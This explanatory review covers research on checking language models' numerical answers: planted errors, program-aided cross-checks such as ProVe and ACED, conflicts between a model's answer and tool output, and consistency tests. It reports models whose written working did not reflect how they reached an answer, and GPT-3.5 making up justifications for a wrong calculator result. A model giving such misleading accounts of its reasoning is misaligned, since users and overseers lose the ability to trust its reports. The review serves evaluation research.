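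None of these experiments showed a model its own recalled figure and measured whether the figure it then derived moved towards the recalled one. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a closer test. It gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school word problems, with the correct calculation left in and a sentence added that attributed a wrong result to the problem's author. Average accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, and GPT-5.2's didn't fall at all, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 90% to 73%.

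A visible wrong figure can affect a model's answer indirectly. In one problem about an exercise plan, the correct working reached 45 squats, and the added sentence claimed that 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself kept growing, and answered 60 instead of adopting the 4.

### Wrong values carried forward

If a model builds on a wrong intermediate value, its final answer can be wrong too. Aravindan and Kejriwal also changed one result in the opening steps, for example writing 42 + 14 = 54, and let the model finish. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In a separate test, they changed the units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on the 100 problems in each test.

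| Model | Arithmetic test, original steps | Arithmetic test, planted error | Unit test, original steps | Unit test, changed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 | 99 | 96 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 | 100 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 95 | 98 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 94 | 97 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98 | 92 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | 99 | 91 |
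| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 | 97 | 96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 | 97 | 77 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 | 95 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | 87 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | 85 | 74 |
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | 83 | 50 |

The larger models repaired most of the arithmetic errors. Differences of two or three points on 100 problems may be chance. The unit results are harder to interpret because the changed steps were meant to stay mathematically valid and, as Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer. Some answers counted as wrong may therefore be right in another unit. Others were real failures. For example, one question asked for minutes, and GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600, the time in seconds.

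These tests probably understate the danger for factual quantities. A model can detect that 42 + 14 is not 54 by redoing the addition, but it has nothing in the conversation to check a wrongly recalled population against. If it then gives a per-person figure in the same conversation, it may calculate that figure from the wrong population, and the two routes will agree on a wrong answer.

Older work shows that GPT-4 recovers from a planted error less often when the error is repeated. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered numbers in correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, the collection that Aravindan and Kejriwal also used. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 95% of the time when the correct number had appeared earlier in the text, 79% of the time when the altered number was a newly calculated result, and 26% of the time when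 the same wrong result appeared twice.

Yee and colleagues also found that models often recovered from errors without showing it in the text. When they raised one calculated number by 1, Claude 3 Opus still got 68% of the problems right, but it pointed out the error or visibly reworked the step in fewer than 3% of its responses. In most of the successful cases, therefore, the written working didn't lead to the answer. In a cross-check, an answer that appears to be derived may have come from somewhere else.

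### Precautions and the support for them

None of these studies ran the recall-versus-derivation test with and without each precaution, so the support for all of them is indirect.

Asking for each part in a separate conversation is the best-supported approach. It keeps a wrong value in one answer out of the next, which matters given GPT-4's trouble with repeated errors. It also hides the question the parts will be used to answer, which Arcuschin and colleagues' findings on changed facts suggest is worthwhile. Doing the final calculation outside the conversations ensures that the derived answer follows from the parts.

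The evidence for withholding the recalled answer is clear for small models but weaker for large ones, which the false sentence barely affected. Withholding the answer takes no extra work, but it can't remove a bias the model already has. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models fitted their reasoning to an answer even when the prompt didn't supply one.

A fresh conversation can also help a model judge its own reasoning. In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for one case, found that it failed, and declared that no solution existed for that case or any higher one. When the researchers showed the model this step in a new conversation, it called the deduction invalid. DeepSeek R1 likewise recognised illogical steps in its own solutions.

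Warning a model to watch for mistakes is a weaker substitute. When Yee and colleagues added a warning to the GSM8K problems with planted errors, Claude 3 Opus's share of right answers rose from 70% to 77%, and GPT-4's from 79% to 80%. With the warning, Claude 3 Opus's corrections were visible in 16% of responses, up from 3%.

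## Written reasoning against executed programs

When a model answers with a program instead of written working, the computer does the arithmetic, but the model still interprets the question and chooses the operations. In written working, a model may write 53 − 35 = 8. A Python interpreter doesn't make that mistake, but if the model wrote a division where the problem needs a remainder, the interpreter will carry it out. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples, and also collects problems on which the two routes gave the same wrong answer.

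In one problem, a hunter killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night, and "three times as many wolves as cougars". How many animals did he kill in all? He killed 12 cougars and 36 wolves today, which with last night's 25 animals makes 73. GPT-3.5's written solution and its program both multiplied last night's 15 cougars by three, instead of today's 12, and gave 82.

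Using a different method doesn't help if both methods rely on the same misreading of the question. In another problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and brings in $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years pass before the owner starts earning money. GPT-4o's written solution divided 90 by 7.5, while its program added up the profit year by until it reached $90. Both gave 12, the year in which the owner breaks even, but the reference answer is 13, the first year in which the owner is ahead.

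Sometimes the program stores an answer without calculating it. Qwen3-Coder misread a column in a bus timetable, and its program stored the wrong arrival time as the answer. Both routes can also use the same wrong method. To find the remainder of a 30-digit number divided by 4, GPT-4o added up the digits in both its written reasoning and its code, a shortcut that works for division by 9 but not by 4.

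### From program-aided solving to cross-checking

Program-aided solving began in 2022 with two methods, PAL (program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts. Both had a model write Python code and took the program's output as the answer. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefit on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Allowing the model one block of code raised its accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over forbidding code. When it could run code repeatedly and revise its solution, it got 69.7% right. Zhou and colleagues then told the model to check its answers with more code and gave answers that passed the check more weight in a vote, which raised accuracy to 84.3%.

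*MathPrompter* (Imani, Du and Shrivastava, 2023) uses agreement between two routes as a measure of confidence. It replaces the numbers in a problem with letters and asks the model for both an algebraic expression and a Python function. It evaluates the two on several sets of random values and puts in the real numbers only if the results match. Two formulas that match on several random inputs are almost certainly equivalent, but they can both be wrong in the same way, because a mistake such as "three times last night's cougars" gives matching results in algebra and in Python.

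In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) tested whether agreement among a model's programs is a better guide to correctness than agreement among its written solutions. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 60% of the answers in which it has 60% confidence. Programs were better calibrated in all ten comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they roughly halved the calibration error, but in only five of the ten with Llama 2 models. Programs were usually more accurate too, which could explain the better calibration, but for the OpenAI models the calibration advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for accuracy.

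The next step was to use programs to check individual written solutions. *Not All Votes Count!* (Toh, Ghosal and Poria, 2024) introduced the ProVe method. A model writes 16 solutions to a problem, and a second model translates each one into a Python program. ProVe discards every solution whose program returns a different answer from the written one, then takes a majority vote among the rest. If none remain, it takes the vote among all 16.

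On a random sample of 5,000 correct and incorrect solutions, the comparison flagged 66.1% of the wrong ones and 2.7% of the right ones. The errors it missed were mostly misunderstandings of the problem. Toh and colleagues examined 50 school word problems from GSM8K that Llama 3.2 1B got wrong both with ordinary voting and with ProVe. With ordinary voting, 20% of the errors were miscalculations and 68% were misunderstandings. With ProVe, those shares were 0% and 82%.

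Of the 13 open models that Toh and colleagues tested, ProVe helped the weak ones most. It raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18 percentage points, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's and Gemma 2 9B's by less than one. Part of Llama 2 7B's gain probably comes from the translator, Phi-3-mini, which was also given the problem. On its own, with majority voting, Phi-3-mini solved 92% of GSM8K problems, compared with 41% for Llama 2 7B.

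### How ACED weighs solutions against programs

A ProVe program starts from a written solution, so it can repeat any misreading of the problem in that solution. *ACED* (Lu, Geng and Luo, 2026) instead has a coding model write programs from the problem alone. For each problem, the method collects 16 written solutions and 16 programs. It keeps the most common written answer unless another answer has enough combined support from the written solutions and programs.

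Simply adding up the votes can hide how the support is distributed. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with ten written solutions and ten programs:

| Answer | Written solutions | Programs | Simple count | Combined support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | (9 + 1) × (0 + 1) = 10 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 8 | (1 + 1) × (7 + 1) = 16 |
| Three others, each | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 2 |

In a simple count, A wins 9 to 8, although no program supports it. ACED adds one to each count and multiplies the results, which puts B ahead 16 to 10. Multiplying favours answers with support from both routes. Adding one, known as *smoothing*, stops a single zero from ruling an answer out.

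The full rule also gives the programs a weight, λ. Suppose *w* written solutions and *p* programs give the alternative answer, and *w*₀ and *p*₀ give the default. The alternative's margin is

margin = ln((*w* + 1) ÷ (*w*₀ + 1)) + λ · ln((*p* + 1) ÷ (*p*₀ + 1))

ACED switches to the alternative with the largest margin if that margin exceeds a threshold. In the example, λ is 1, and B's margin over A is ln(16 ÷ 10), or about 0.47.

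Lu and colleagues chose λ and the threshold by trying 48 combinations on 500 training problems and taking one with the highest accuracy among those that spoiled no more than ten correct answers. With 16 programs, they chose a weight of 4 and a threshold of zero. The default therefore wins ties but has no other advantage, and the programs count for far more than the written solutions. In the example, B's support becomes 2 × 8⁴ = 8,192, while A's stays at 10. Even if all 16 written solutions agree, the method rejects their answer when the programs split 12 to 4 against it, but not when they split 11 to 5.

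The fairest test used models of equal size. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the programs for the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The last two columns compare each method with the majority answer from the written solutions.

| Method | Correct | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of written solutions | 1,053 | 79.8% | – | – |
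| Majority of programs | 1,090 | 82.6% | 129 | 92 |
| ACED, choosing only among written answers | 1,152 | 87.3% | 117 | 18 |
| ACED, choosing among all answers | 1,169 | 88.6% | 152 | 36 |

ACED gained more than program voting and spoiled far fewer correct answers, but the voting rule isn't the only reason. Its programs came from a different prompt, with instructions to identify the exact quantity requested and not to return a subtotal. In Lu and colleagues' other setting, a plain majority of these programs got 1,143 problems right, compared with 1,090 for programs from the ordinary prompt. Combining ACED's programs with the written solutions added only three more correct answers.

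Ordinary program voting scores the same in both settings, which suggests that both used the same programs. If so, about 53 of ACED's 79 extra correct answers in the table come from the better programs, and the other 26 come from combining those programs with the written solutions. Telling the model to read the question carefully may therefore have helped more than the mathematics of the vote.

ACED's largest gain, from 31.8% to 86.9%, also came in that other setting, where a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions and the 7-billion-parameter coder still wrote the programs. Much of the gain comes from bringing in a better model, since the 7-billion-parameter writer reaches 79.8% without any programs.

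ACED changed six correct answers to wrong ones in that setting, and Lu and colleagues traced all six to misreadings. In one problem, a box of 90 contact lenses costs $90 after a discount, and the question asks for the price per pair when someone buys two boxes. The majority answer from written reasoning was $2, which is correct, but 13 of the 16 programs calculated the price of a single lens and returned $1.

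Another six programs compounded a 20% price rise that should have applied to the original price each time. People make this mistake too. Saparkhan and colleagues explain $9,360, the correct answer to a problem about pay rises, as three years of compound growth from $7,200, which would actually give about $9,583. The $9,360 comes from adding 10% of the initial salary each year.

### Flagging an error and choosing an answer

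A disagreement between the routes can serve as a warning or as a reason to switch answers. From the results for ordinary program voting, we can estimate separately how well each use works. The program majority differed from the written majority on 327 problems. We can calculate the remaining counts from that total and the numbers of fixed and spoiled answers.

| Written majority and program majority | Problems |
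|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 961 |
| Same answer, wrong | 31 |
| Different answers, only the program majority right | 129 |
| Different answers, only the written majority right | 92 |
| Different answers, both wrong | 106 |

The comparison works well as a warning. It flags 235 of the 266 wrong written answers (88%), along with 92 correct ones. When the two majorities agree, about 3% of the answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the written majority's answers overall.

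However, the errors are correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.45. Both majorities are wrong on 137 problems, compared with about 46 if the errors were independent. The check still catches most errors because the two wrong answers usually differ. They match in 31 of the 137 cases, or 23%.

ProVe caught a smaller share of errors, 66%, but wrongly flagged only 2.7% of right answers, compared with about 9% above. A program that follows a written solution has fewer chances to introduce a new error or correct an old one. The comparison is approximate because ProVe's figures are for single solutions from other models, while the earlier figures are for majorities of 16.

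Choosing the right answer is harder. Switching to the program majority after every flag fixes 129 wrong answers but makes 92 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 37 from 327 changes. In about a third of the flagged cases neither answer is right, so no rule for choosing between them can help. Even a perfect choice between the two majorities would get only 1,182 of the 1,319 problems right. ACED came close to that figure, but it had better programs and access to the less common answers.

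When a user has one written answer and one program's answer and the two disagree, these results support investigating much more than they support automatically accepting the program's number.

### Stronger models and harder problems

Saparkhan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large. The first three are the most capable models in these studies, but all five are well behind the leading models of late 2026. They took 500 problems from each of five collections, including GSM8K, MATH and FinQA (questions on company accounts). The first written answer and the first program agreed 78.6% of the time, and more often for the stronger reasoning models.

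Saparkhan and colleagues used agreement to decide when to stop generating solutions. They called an answer "safe" if it was right, or if it was wrong and a vote over the full set of samples would be wrong too, so a misreading that every sample repeats counts as safe. They estimated that answers on which the routes agreed were safe at least 99% of the time for every model. They describe eight cases of agreement on a wrong answer, and in seven of them the full vote was also wrong. The 99% figure is therefore evidence that further sampling would seldom help, but it doesn't show how often agreed answers are right.

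Combining written solutions with programs made the chosen answers slightly more accurate. Across all models and collections, the majority answer from 40 written solutions was right 84.6% of the time, and an equal mix of written solutions and programs raised this to 85.6%. Continuing to sample only when the first written answer and the first program disagreed also gave 85.6%, with an average of 6.3 samples instead of 40. Stopping when the first two written solutions agreed was less accurate, which supports the idea that a program is a better check than a second written solution.

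Which route is more accurate depends on the subject. On MATH, a set of competition problems and the hardest mathematics tested, a single written solution was right 66.0% of the time on average and a single program 55.8%. DeepSeek-R1's majority vote on MATH was 88.8% accurate whether it used written solutions alone or combined them with programs. Programs did better on FinQA, which covers company accounts. DeepSeek-R1's majority vote there was 73.4% accurate with programs alone and 68.6% with written solutions alone. Combining the two gave 71.2%, so adding written solutions to the programs lowered accuracy.

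## The model's own answer against a tool's answer

Suppose a model's own figure for a town's population is 48,000, and a database returns 4,800. A program outside the model that has both numbers can flag the conflict by comparing them. Often, though, the database's figure goes straight into the model's conversation. The model must then detect the conflict and pick a number by itself, and the user may never learn of it.

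An outside comparison misses shared errors, but a model that arbitrates alone can also give up a right answer that it already had.

### Comparing the answers from outside

In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models each question twice, telling them once to use only their memory and once to use only tools. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024) and two multiple-choice tests (MMLU and GPQA Diamond). An answer "from memory" here means any answer given without tools, so the model may have worked it out rather than recalled it.

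The paper gives the share of questions on which each answer was right. We can use these shares to work out how well an outside comparison would have checked the tool-free answers.

| Model | Wrong tool-free answers flagged | Right tool-free answers flagged | Agreed answers that are wrong | Flags on which the tool-assisted answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 4% | 11% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61% | 4% | 10% | 41% |
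| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 4% | 15% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59% | 16% | 15% | 31% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 61% | 14% | 7% |
| Watt 8B | 63% | 36% | 33% | 10% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 88% | 78% | 36% | 1% |

GPT-4o's catch rate of 55% is well below the 88% for majorities of programs and written solutions on GSM8K, probably in part because multiple-choice questions offer so few wrong answers. When both of GPT-4o's answers were wrong, they matched 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the GSM8K majorities.

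When the two answers conflicted, the tool-assisted one was often wrong. With Qwen2.5 72B, the tool-free answer was right in 43% of conflicts and the tool-assisted one in 31%. Cheng and colleagues found the most conflicts in arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, where the conflict rate was often above 70%, and attribute them to models approximating where a calculator is exact. That can't be the main explanation for the three models at the bottom of the table, whose tool-assisted answers were nearly always wrong when the two conflicted. A working calculator seldom makes mistakes, so these models probably used their tools badly. The paper's text gives an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the rates in its table average about 40%.

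Each model then had to resolve its own conflicts. When only one of the two answers was right, GPT-4o chose the wrong one about 42% of the time, whether the wrong answer was the tool's or its own. If those rates apply to the conflicts in the table, GPT-4o would choose the right answer in about 41% of them, while always taking the tool-assisted answer would be right in 51%.

### Checking a result against an expectation

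People catch many calculator errors without redoing the calculation, because they have a rough idea of the result. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 120 × 131, which a person might expect to be around 10,000 and to end in zero. The exact product is 15,720. An answer of 157,200 is too large, 15,723 has the wrong last digit, and −15,720 has the wrong sign. But 15,920 passes all three checks, so catching that error takes a fuller calculation.

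To find out whether models make such checks, the researchers generated 300 equations with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). They gave each model the equation together with a calculator's result and asked for the answer. In the faulty condition, they replaced a digit in the correct result (25 became 21), changed its magnitude (25 became 205) or flipped its sign (25 became −25). The warning in the last column was a short note that the tool can be wrong, with a request to verify its output.

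| Model | No calculator, best prompt | Correct calculator | Faulty calculator | Faulty calculator, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% | 82% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% | 53% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% | 14% |

Every model did worse with the faulty calculator than with none. GPT-3.5 could solve 85% of the equations by itself but only 23% with the faulty calculator, mostly because it copied the wrong result and made up a justification. The warning helped every model except Command-R. When GPT-3.5 also had to reason step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

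The models were better at spotting a wrong result than at replacing it. In a second test, Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 wrong results with 300 right ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without a warning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% correctly, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. Warnings made the two smaller models reject far more results, including many right ones.

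Whether the models detected an error had little to do with its size and more to do with how many characters had changed. Changing 123 to −123 moves the value by 246 but adds only one character, while changing it to 119 moves the value by 4 but alters two. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were best at detecting wrong signs, GPT-3.5 and Command-R at wrong magnitudes, and Command-R+ at wrong last digits. All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the answer was above a million. A user therefore can't assume that a model will detect a budget figure that is ten times too large just because a person would.

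These models are now several generations old. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) reports a similar test of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems. In each attempt, at most one tool result was secretly altered. Both models solved every problem when the tools worked. When a result was altered, Haiku got 21 of 29 right and Sonnet 22 of 27.

The researchers then added a compulsory check, prompting the model after it submitted its answer to review its reasoning and tool use and submit again. With this check, both models correctly answered every problem with an altered result. Each model wrongly distrusted a correct tool output in only one of 31 attempts, and still gave the right answer.

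Some of the checks relied on an expectation about the answer, as in the multiplication example. Haiku used a tool to solve *x*² − 11*x* + 24 = 0, and the tool returned only the root 8. Haiku wrote that a quadratic equation typically has two solutions, then factored the expression and found the other root, 3.

Making the check optional was much less effective. When the models could choose to consult a separate reviewer or a verification tool, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. They called the reviewer in 7 of 54 attempts and the verification tool in 19 of 55, though they sometimes checked the result in other ways.

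The perfect scores with the compulsory check warrant some caution because the problems were easy enough to solve without tools and the fault affected only one call. In 11 of the 55 attempts with compulsory checking, the model repeated the call and received the correct value. Repeating the call would only confirm the wrong value if the fault were persistent, as in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), where a calculator returns the same wrong value each time for the same expression.

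### Which answer the model keeps

To measure whether a model chooses correctly when its own answer conflicts with a tool's, researchers need to know what it would have answered without the tool. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) first asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer 542 factual questions without tools, and required a best guess. They then repeated each question in a new prompt with a tool output that they had set to be right or wrong.

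One question was who played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH. A model correctly answered Harry Morgan. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, the model gave that name instead.

This was the usual outcome. The four instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow users' requests, kept a correct answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When their own answer was wrong and the tool's was correct, they followed the tool 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer 78.4% to 86.0% of the time. The models followed the tool at similar rates whether it was right or wrong. In a single test, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B kept 21% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong.

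Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool outputs and found none in which the model mentioned that the tool disagreed with what it knew. An outside check could have detected the disagreement by comparing the tool's output with the model's own answer, which was on record.

Few of these questions concern quantities. Varlamov and colleagues removed questions that require a calculation, then selected the final set from 575 others, of which 304 have a person as the answer and 155 a date or year. The rates may therefore differ for quantities. A model can recompute a sum or judge whether a population is plausible, which it can't do with an actor's name. But a figure that is off by 5% looks as plausible as the right one.

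One of the benchmark's side experiments suggests that making a wrong answer implausible may not be enough to make models resist it. The researchers replaced the wrong answers with much more distant ones, such as a year that was off by 80 to 400 years instead of 1 to 15. None of the four instruction-tuned models kept its correct answer significantly more often, but when their own answers were also wrong, the models repeated the distant answers less often than the closer ones.

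*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) covers newer models and more kinds of tool. On questions the models could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted a corrupted answer 56.4% of the time on average when it came from a search, 33.5% when it came from a code executor and 26.8% when it came from another AI agent. They sometimes did so even when the answer was unrelated to the question or contained a large numerical error.

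In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned between 33.3% and 40.0% of their correct answers. The questions came from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Models often have good reason to trust a search result over memory for such facts, so the rates may be lower for stable quantities.

More capable models don't always defer less to tools. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a program that classifies the points of a network. Among Qwen2.5 models large enough to use it, agreement with the program rose from 60% to 98% as the models got larger, even where a better source was available. *ToolGate* (2026) found a much lower rate on questions about images, where a wrong tool output turned a right answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Deference evidently depends on the task and the kind of tool as well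 as on the model.

Models can also make the opposite mistake, keeping to their own reasoning when a tool has given them the correct result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers from four models on four sets of difficult mathematics problems. This mistake caused at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and problem set. Even a sound calculator can lower accuracy if the model uses it badly. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), giving a Llama 3.2 model a calculator corrected 10 of its answers to GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, but made 219 correct answers wrong.

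### Training models to arbitrate, and the cost

Varlamov and colleagues tried to teach the four instruction-tuned models when to follow the tool. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained them on the right response to each conflict. Half of the examples had a correct tool output and half a wrong one, so always distrusting the tool would not have worked. The table shows the results on questions the models had not seen in training. Its last column shows how often the model declined to answer after the tool returned an error message. The percentages before and after training come from somewhat different sets of questions, so the differences are approximate.

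| Model | Kept its right answer, before → after | Followed a right tool, before → after | Declined after a tool error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 31.6% | 93.1% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% → 26.9% | 86.3% → 91.8% | 99.5% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% → 3.3% | 91.8% → 97.7% | 80.6% → 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% → 53.4% | 86.0% → 57.9% | 73.9% → 16.2% |

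Llama and Gemma became better at telling right tool outputs from wrong ones, but they still gave up most of their correct answers. Qwen followed the tool even more than before. Mistral kept far more of its correct answers, but mainly because it stopped relying on tools in general. A second method, direct preference optimisation, which trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, also helped Llama and Gemma, but by smaller amounts.

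Prompt instructions involved a similar trade-off. Telling Llama that the tool might be wrong raised the share of correct answers it kept by 13 percentage points, but also made the model follow correct tools 7 points less often and decline to answer after errors 61 points less often. Asking it to point out conflicts, and to withhold the answer if it couldn't settle them, cut its use of correct tool outputs from 88% to 24%. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and remedy, the model became less likely to decline when it should have.

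That side effect can undermine a cross-check. If a lookup fails and the model answers from memory instead, a program that compares this answer with another recalled one may find that they agree, even though neither number came from the database.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, the researchers also tested an outside program that changed the instructions given to the model when the model's recorded answer differed from the tool's. The program never changed the instructions when the two answers agreed. With Gemma, it raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in cases where the model had been right and the tool wrong, but with Llama it had no clear effect. In 41% to 42% of conflict cases, the program couldn't act because the model had given no usable answer to compare with the tool's.

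### Wrong values inside longer tasks

For many quantities, such as last night's sales or a broadcast's average viewing time, the model has no figure to remember, so it can doubt the tool's number only if it doesn't fit the rest of the information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested this with records of automated tasks on an e-commerce platform. They stopped each task at a chosen step, put a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error message into the record, and had a model finish the task. They built 167 such sets and ran ten models on them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

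The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the tool returned the right value, 51% to 56% when it returned an explicit error message, and 28% to 40% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The wrong value therefore lowered completion more than the error message did. The models noticed and acted on a wrong value in only 21% (Qwen3.5-122B) to 34% (Claude Opus 4.8) of the runs.

The researchers created some of the errors by moving a number into a neighbouring range. Models noticed these more often than any other type, in 34% of runs, but completed only 22% of the affected tasks. Some wrong numbers would not have mattered to the business. In one case, the average watch time was 64 seconds in one version and 77 in the other, but both were above the 60-second threshold that decided the next step. Another language model judged that about two-thirds of the numerical errors would have changed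 the outcome.

Models didn't always correct the errors they noticed. Zhang and colleagues set up the tests so that calling the original tool again could recover the right value. When a model noticed the error, it succeeded in 66% of runs if it called that tool again and 39% if it didn't. Some models recovered good evidence and then misused it. One worked out the correct timestamps for a broadcast, then redefined the opening period it was supposed to examine and selected the wrong viewer comment.

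As a remedy, the researchers added a step requiring the model to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three models they tested noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but the gains in completed tasks were modest, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before.

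## The same quantity in other units, notations and wordings

A user can also check a number without a tool or a second method, by changing the question in a way that has a known effect on the answer. If the lengths in a question are converted from metres to centimetres, the total length should stay the same. If a recipe for four people becomes one for eight, the amount of flour should double. When a model's answers break such a rule, at least one is wrong, and the user can tell without knowing the right answer.

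### Rules that the true answers must follow

Software testers have used this method, which they call *metamorphic testing*, since the 1990s. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied it to AI systems whose decisions people cannot easily grade. They write a rule in two parts:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

P is a relation between the questions x₁, x₂, …, such as "the second question is the first with its lengths in centimetres". Q is the relation that the true answers y₁, y₂, … must then satisfy, such as "the two answers are equal". If P holds and the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong. As with the consistency floor, the check misses errors that satisfy Q.

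A consistency check doesn't have to require equal answers. The men's 100-metre world record can only fall, so a forecast of the record for 2040 should not be higher than the forecast for 2028. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions, then made the suspects' criminal records worse and asked again. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one.

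Very strong systems also break such rules, though seldom badly. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, scores positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't affect the game, but doing so changed the program's score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

### Five ways to rewrite a number

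*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) reports the most direct test for numerical word problems. It uses 3,600 short problems generated from six templates. In one template, a carpenter cuts several boards of equal length. The generating program stored each answer as an exact fraction, so rounding could not make two versions of a problem differ.

The program then rewrote the numbers in each problem, using between one and three of five kinds of rewrite. It could turn 0.5 into 1/2, 8230 into 8.23 × 10³, 0.25 into 25%, 12 into "twelve", or 2 metres into 200 centimetres. The originals and rewrites together made 8,600 prompts. The unit rewrites changed only the given quantities, and the question still asked for the answer in the original unit.

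Five open systems answered every prompt. Two were the same model, Qwen3.5 9B, compressed to different degrees (Q4 and Q8). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Standard wording | Scientific notation | Other units | Fractions | Percentages | Number words | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 96.3 |
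| Qwen3.5 9B (Q4) | 99.5 | 90.2 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Q8) | 99.5 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 84.8 |

Each rewrite covers only the 1,000 problems that Atta-Duncan selected for it, so the columns are not directly comparable. For instance, Mistral Small 4 scored 91.4% with percentages, barely below the 91.6% it scored on the same problems in their standard wording. Fractions, however, lowered accuracy by six to nine percentage points for every system except GPT-OSS-20B.

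Accuracy fell most when the units were changed. Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% of the unit problems right in their standard wording and 69.9% after conversion. Of the 301 errors after conversion, 265 differed from the right answer by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres, and the total is required in metres. The model correctly worked out 3,630 centimetres, then answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

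All but 12 of these 265 errors came from two of the four templates that used other units, so the failure rate would not carry over to unit conversions in general. The model's replies to the converted problems had a median length of only 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for working out a conversion. The median was 109 tokens when the problem contained fractions.

Comparing the versions would have exposed nearly all the errors. Mistral Small 4 gave the same wrong answer to every version of a problem for only 10 of the 3,600 problems (0.3%), and the other four systems did so for four in total.

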